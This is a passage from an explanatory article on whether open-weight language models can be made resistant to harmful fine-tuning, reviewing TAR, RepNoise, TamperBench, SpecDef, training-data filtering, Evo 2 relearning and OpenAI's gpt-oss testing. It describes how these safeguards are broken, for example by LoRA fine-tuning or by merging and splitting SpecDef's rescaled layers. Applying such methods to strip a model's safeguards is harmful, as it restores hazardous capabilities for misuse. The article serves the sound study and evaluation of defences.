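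| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Top harmfulness ratings on 330 harmful requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The test scores are percentages, and Qi and colleagues gave TAR the benefit of the doubt by reporting the better of two formats for each test. On mathematics problems, the model often began an answer and then trailed off into unrelated words and computer code. It did the same on harmless biology questions. When asked "What is microbiology?", the second checkpoint produced gibberish in several languages. Over 100 such questions, its answers had an average perplexity of 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the undefended model. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so garbled text scores high.

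The original paper reported the fall in general knowledge and called it a modest trade-off. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a model can do fairly well on it while being unable to write a coherent paragraph. More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that removing weapons knowledge made the model more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the new training partly overwrote its refusal training.

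### Twenty-eight attacks, two of them LoRA

The TAR paper's main result was an average over 28 attacks, but many were similar. In the biology tests, 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence.

This has little effect on the average. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 26 attacks leave the model at 28% and the two LoRA attacks bring it back to 65%. The average is 30.6%, which makes the defence look effective. But an attacker would use LoRA rather than pick an attack at random, so a security claim should be judged by the 65% figure.

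### What the developers disclosed and changed

Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed in the first version of their paper that TAR did not withstand LoRA attacks, and suggested that later work could easily fix this. Qi and colleagues object that the paper gave this weakness too little weight in its security claims.

Tamirisa and colleagues also found the causes of two of the problems. The first checkpoint answered correctly in a different format because the ordinary text used to preserve the model's abilities contained a lot of the biology they wanted it to forget. They cleaned the data and trained again. The second cause was a bug in a public software library, which had replaced their random seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks had presented the data only in orders already used in the model's defensive training. After correcting this, they confirmed that the outcome of a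 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the data.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) then reduced their claim. The first version of their paper described safeguards that lasted through "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. The version published at ICLR claimed "hundreds of steps" and defined the attacker's budget as, for example, 500. They tested 26 attacks instead of 28, repeating each with different random seeds, and average biology accuracy after the attacks rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. That is still far better than the 61% to 66% of the other methods under the same attacks. Because the figure is an average over repeats, it does not show what an attacker could get by keeping the best run.

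Forcing an attacker to run 1,000 steps instead of 500 increases the computation required, but the increase is tiny for anyone who can run the attack at all. Qi and colleagues estimated that a 1,000-step attack takes about $9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta did for Llama-3-8B, takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$, or some 800,000 times as many.

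Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, also acknowledged its limits, writing that it should not yet be considered a comprehensive defence. They thank Wei and Qi for discussions and feedback in the latest version of their paper. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, separately tested a RepNoise model by fine-tuning it on a different set of harmful conversations. Attacks then succeeded 74.5% of the time, about as often as on an ordinary safety-trained model (72.5%). TAR's version for refusals did only somewhat better, at 63.9%.

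Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions might work better. They also think a safeguard that withstands only harmless fine-tuning would be useful, as long as its developers claim no more than that.

### How to test a defence

Qi and colleagues base their advice to developers on what went wrong. They recommend running every attack several times with different random seeds and reporting the worst result. They also recommend using attack software that many people have already tested, because a faulty attack makes any defence look strong. Developers should search the whole range of attacks that the claim covers, including LoRA unless the claim rules it out. They should also work out how the defence operates and design attacks against that mechanism, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR's unstable first steps.

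They also recommend testing a protected model on a wide range of ordinary tasks and on other kinds of safety, since TAR damaged both. Before claiming "unlearning", developers should ask the test questions in several formats and fine-tune the model on data unrelated to the knowledge they tried to remove, because any knowledge that comes back was never lost.

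## Can open models be made robust against modification?

RepNoise and TAR are two of dozens of published defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to test 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered the model's internal signals as it ran, without changing its weights.

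They followed much of Qi and colleagues' advice. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. They ruled out any configuration that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, by more than a tenth. Without that rule, the most harmful result was a version of Qwen3-8B whose score had fallen from 59% to 18%, which would be of little use to an attacker.

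### Safeguards added to a finished model

A grading program scored each answer to a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were more specific and convincing. After the most damaging attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, the best result among the five defended versions. But the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because specific and convincing replies get higher harmfulness scores, some of TAR's apparent protection may be lost ability.

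Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. Four barely changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others seriously damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them easy to tamper with. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a short attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They tuned two defences against it, then searched again for the best attack. Booster, which like TAR simulates harmful training in advance, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, no version of either defence brought the score below 0.82.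 Booster might therefore help a business whose training data contains a few harmful examples, but it would not stop someone who chose harmful data on purpose.

Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Smaller trials on two larger models gave no sign that size improves robustness, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under a LoRA attack and the 8B version reached 0.83. The experiments also tested only refusals, so they do not show how well safeguards can keep a model from relearning hazardous knowledge.

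### A limit on slowing the attacker down

TamperBench shows that current defences fail, but not whether a better one could succeed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for one large class of defences, those that slow harmful fine-tuning. Rosati also led the earlier work on RepNoise.

In the simplest case, where the loss has the shape of a smooth bowl, the best standard training method is sure to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

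$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the published weights, $\theta_*$ denotes the weights the attacker wants to reach, and $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. When the loss has a less regular shape, the formula is different, but the number of steps still grows with $L$.

A defender has little control over the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$, because a finished model's weights are already close to those that most fine-tuning would aim for. Trapping the attacker at a bad set of weights is also unpromising, since such traps are rare and some training methods escape them. The remaining option is to make the loss curve sharply, so that the attacker has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting.

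Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this idea. A weight matrix stretches its inputs more in some directions than in others. SpecDef multiplies the largest stretches in a few matrices by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds layers that reverse the scaling. The model gives the same answers as before, but an ordinary training step now breaks it, and steps small enough to avoid breaking it don't have any effect.

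SpecDef was tested on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. With the multiplier at 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model made it collapse, at all five training speeds tested. Each of the earlier defences tested, including RepNoise and TAR, failed at one or more of those speeds.

An attacker who understands SpecDef can get around it, however, by merging the added layers back into their neighbours. Even if the change were better hidden, the attacker could split each stretched matrix into several milder ones, so that a stretch of 1,000,000, for example, becomes three stretches of 100. Splitting a matrix into $k$ parts reduces a stretch of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ in each part. The attacker's model grows in proportion to $k$, while the defender's multiplier has to grow exponentially to keep up. In a test with one protected layer, the attacker needed two extra layers to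 overcome a multiplier of a million and three to overcome a billion. When the researchers protected nearly all of a small model, undoing the strongest version raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

Under standard assumptions about how networks behave, the proof covers any defence that works only by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can reduce accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but cannot provide security against capable ones. SpecDef also blocks all fine-tuning, including the legitimate kind a law firm or hospital might want. The proof does not cover a model that never learned the hazardous material, because an attacker would have to teach it something new.

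### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes hazardous material from a model's initial training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this safeguard withstands modification by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it.

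The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The simpler and stricter version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

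They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer on that test scores 46%, far above chance, so they first removed every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others.

The attack fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, over about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores. TAR and RepNoise had failed this check, and passing it is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's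 internal representations of hazardous text, quickly stopped working under the same harmless training.

Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result when they included the strictly filtered model in a comparison. At their fastest training speed, it passed 60% on WMDP biology after an average of 126 steps, compared with 66 for TAR. The filtered model started at 40.8%, well above chance, so guessable questions may account for part of the score. The models also differed in size and earlier training. Even so, 126 steps is so far below 10,000 that the 10,000-step figure needs independent confirmation.

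O'Brien and colleagues identify a more basic weakness: a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. When they gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. How much this matters depends on what text the attacker can find, and an attacker who has the right paper may not need a model's help to understand it.

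Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text did not resist harmful fine-tuning more consistently than ordinary ones. O'Brien and his co-authors suggest that a model can pick up rudeness or obedience from almost any text, whereas precise technical facts come from a few documents. Their models were small and not trained as chat assistants, and the tests were all multiple choice, so the results may not apply to the most capable open-weight models.

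### A filtered model that relearned quickly

Developers of biological models had already adopted filtering. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes instead of text, excluded a broad class of viruses from its training data, including some that are dangerous to people. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could restore the missing capability. The team included Henderson and two of TAR's developers, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika.

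The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes and tested it on held-back close relatives. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the held-back sequences as well as it predicted harmless ones from its original training. This took 0.72 GPU-hours, or about 43 minutes on one GPU.

Transfer to more distant groups was much weaker. In one case, 1,000 steps reduced the model's perplexity by about 20%, but it remained higher than on harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker would therefore need data fairly close to the target, though not the target itself.

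The researchers also tested how well Evo 2 could rank the effects of mutations. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, its average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered such viruses out. They got almost the same result, 0.159, without fine-tuning Evo 2, by training a simple statistical model on its internal signals. But Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with no training on genomes, reached about 0.10 by the same method, so much of the 0.159 may come from the labelled examples used to train the statistical model. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say that their findings do not show a real-world threat.

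The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* probably has several causes. Related genomes resemble each other because of common ancestry, so a model that learns some of them also learns a lot about the rest. Knowing one expert fact about biology is less helpful for predicting another. Evo 2 had also learned general patterns from the genomes of many other forms of life, which the attacker could build on.

The experiments also measured different things. The fastest recovery was in predicting sequences, which is easier than answering questions about them or using them. In another of the genome experiments, perplexity fell sharply within 100 steps, while the model's ability to predict a harmful trait barely changed. The 50-step result shows that the model quickly regained one part of the missing capability, but it is weaker evidence about the other parts.

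How easily an attacker can get the data may matter most in practice. The genome team had a public database with more than 10 million relevant sequences. But building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and his co-authors think that obtaining expert text could become an attacker's main obstacle. If so, filtering should protect better when the missing knowledge is hard to collect than when anyone can download it.

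### Tampering with a model before releasing it

OpenAI took another approach before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, assuming that the safeguards would fail and measuring what an attacker would gain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

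They first rewarded the larger version of gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero with little effect on its other abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and, separately, in hacking exercises.

The altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. Training in hacking made little difference, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk threshold, and these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

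The study also suggests that mild filtering of training data may have little effect. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology as would be expected from its general ability, judging by a comparison with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way. This does not contradict the results of the much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from.

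This kind of testing does not rely on a safeguard that may not work, but it helps only while the altered model is weak enough to release. It can also miss what attackers discover later. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also warn against comparing a new model only with those already available, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

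### Expensive or impossible?

Whether any of these defences succeeds depends on the attacker. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), including Henderson, argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the work sufficiently burdensome. *Self-Destructing Models* also aimed to make the attacker's work harder.

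Existing defences add very little to an attacker's burden. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best resistance other researchers had confirmed was only several hundred training steps. Even several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which is still cheap for an organised group.

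Making safeguards harder to remove could still prevent some harm. Many people who would misuse a model have little skill or patience, and a defence that stops half of them may prevent about half of the harm they would have done. Such a defence helps less when one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else. Thousands of text models altered this way are already available online, so most people who want one only have to download it.

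For a catastrophic use such as a biological weapon, a single success could be enough, and the attackers most likely to succeed are also the best able to pay. On this view, only the worst case matters. Rosati and his co-authors point out that a defence that triples the cost of an attack would not stop a state weapons programme. It could still hinder a small group with limited expertise, particularly if the obstacle is specialist data rather than computing time, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle data is.

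Few developers publish tests that would help settle this. As of March 2026, Casper and his co-authors knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose this risk must do adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find, but the article that sets these duties does not specifically require them to test what a model can do after fine-tuning.
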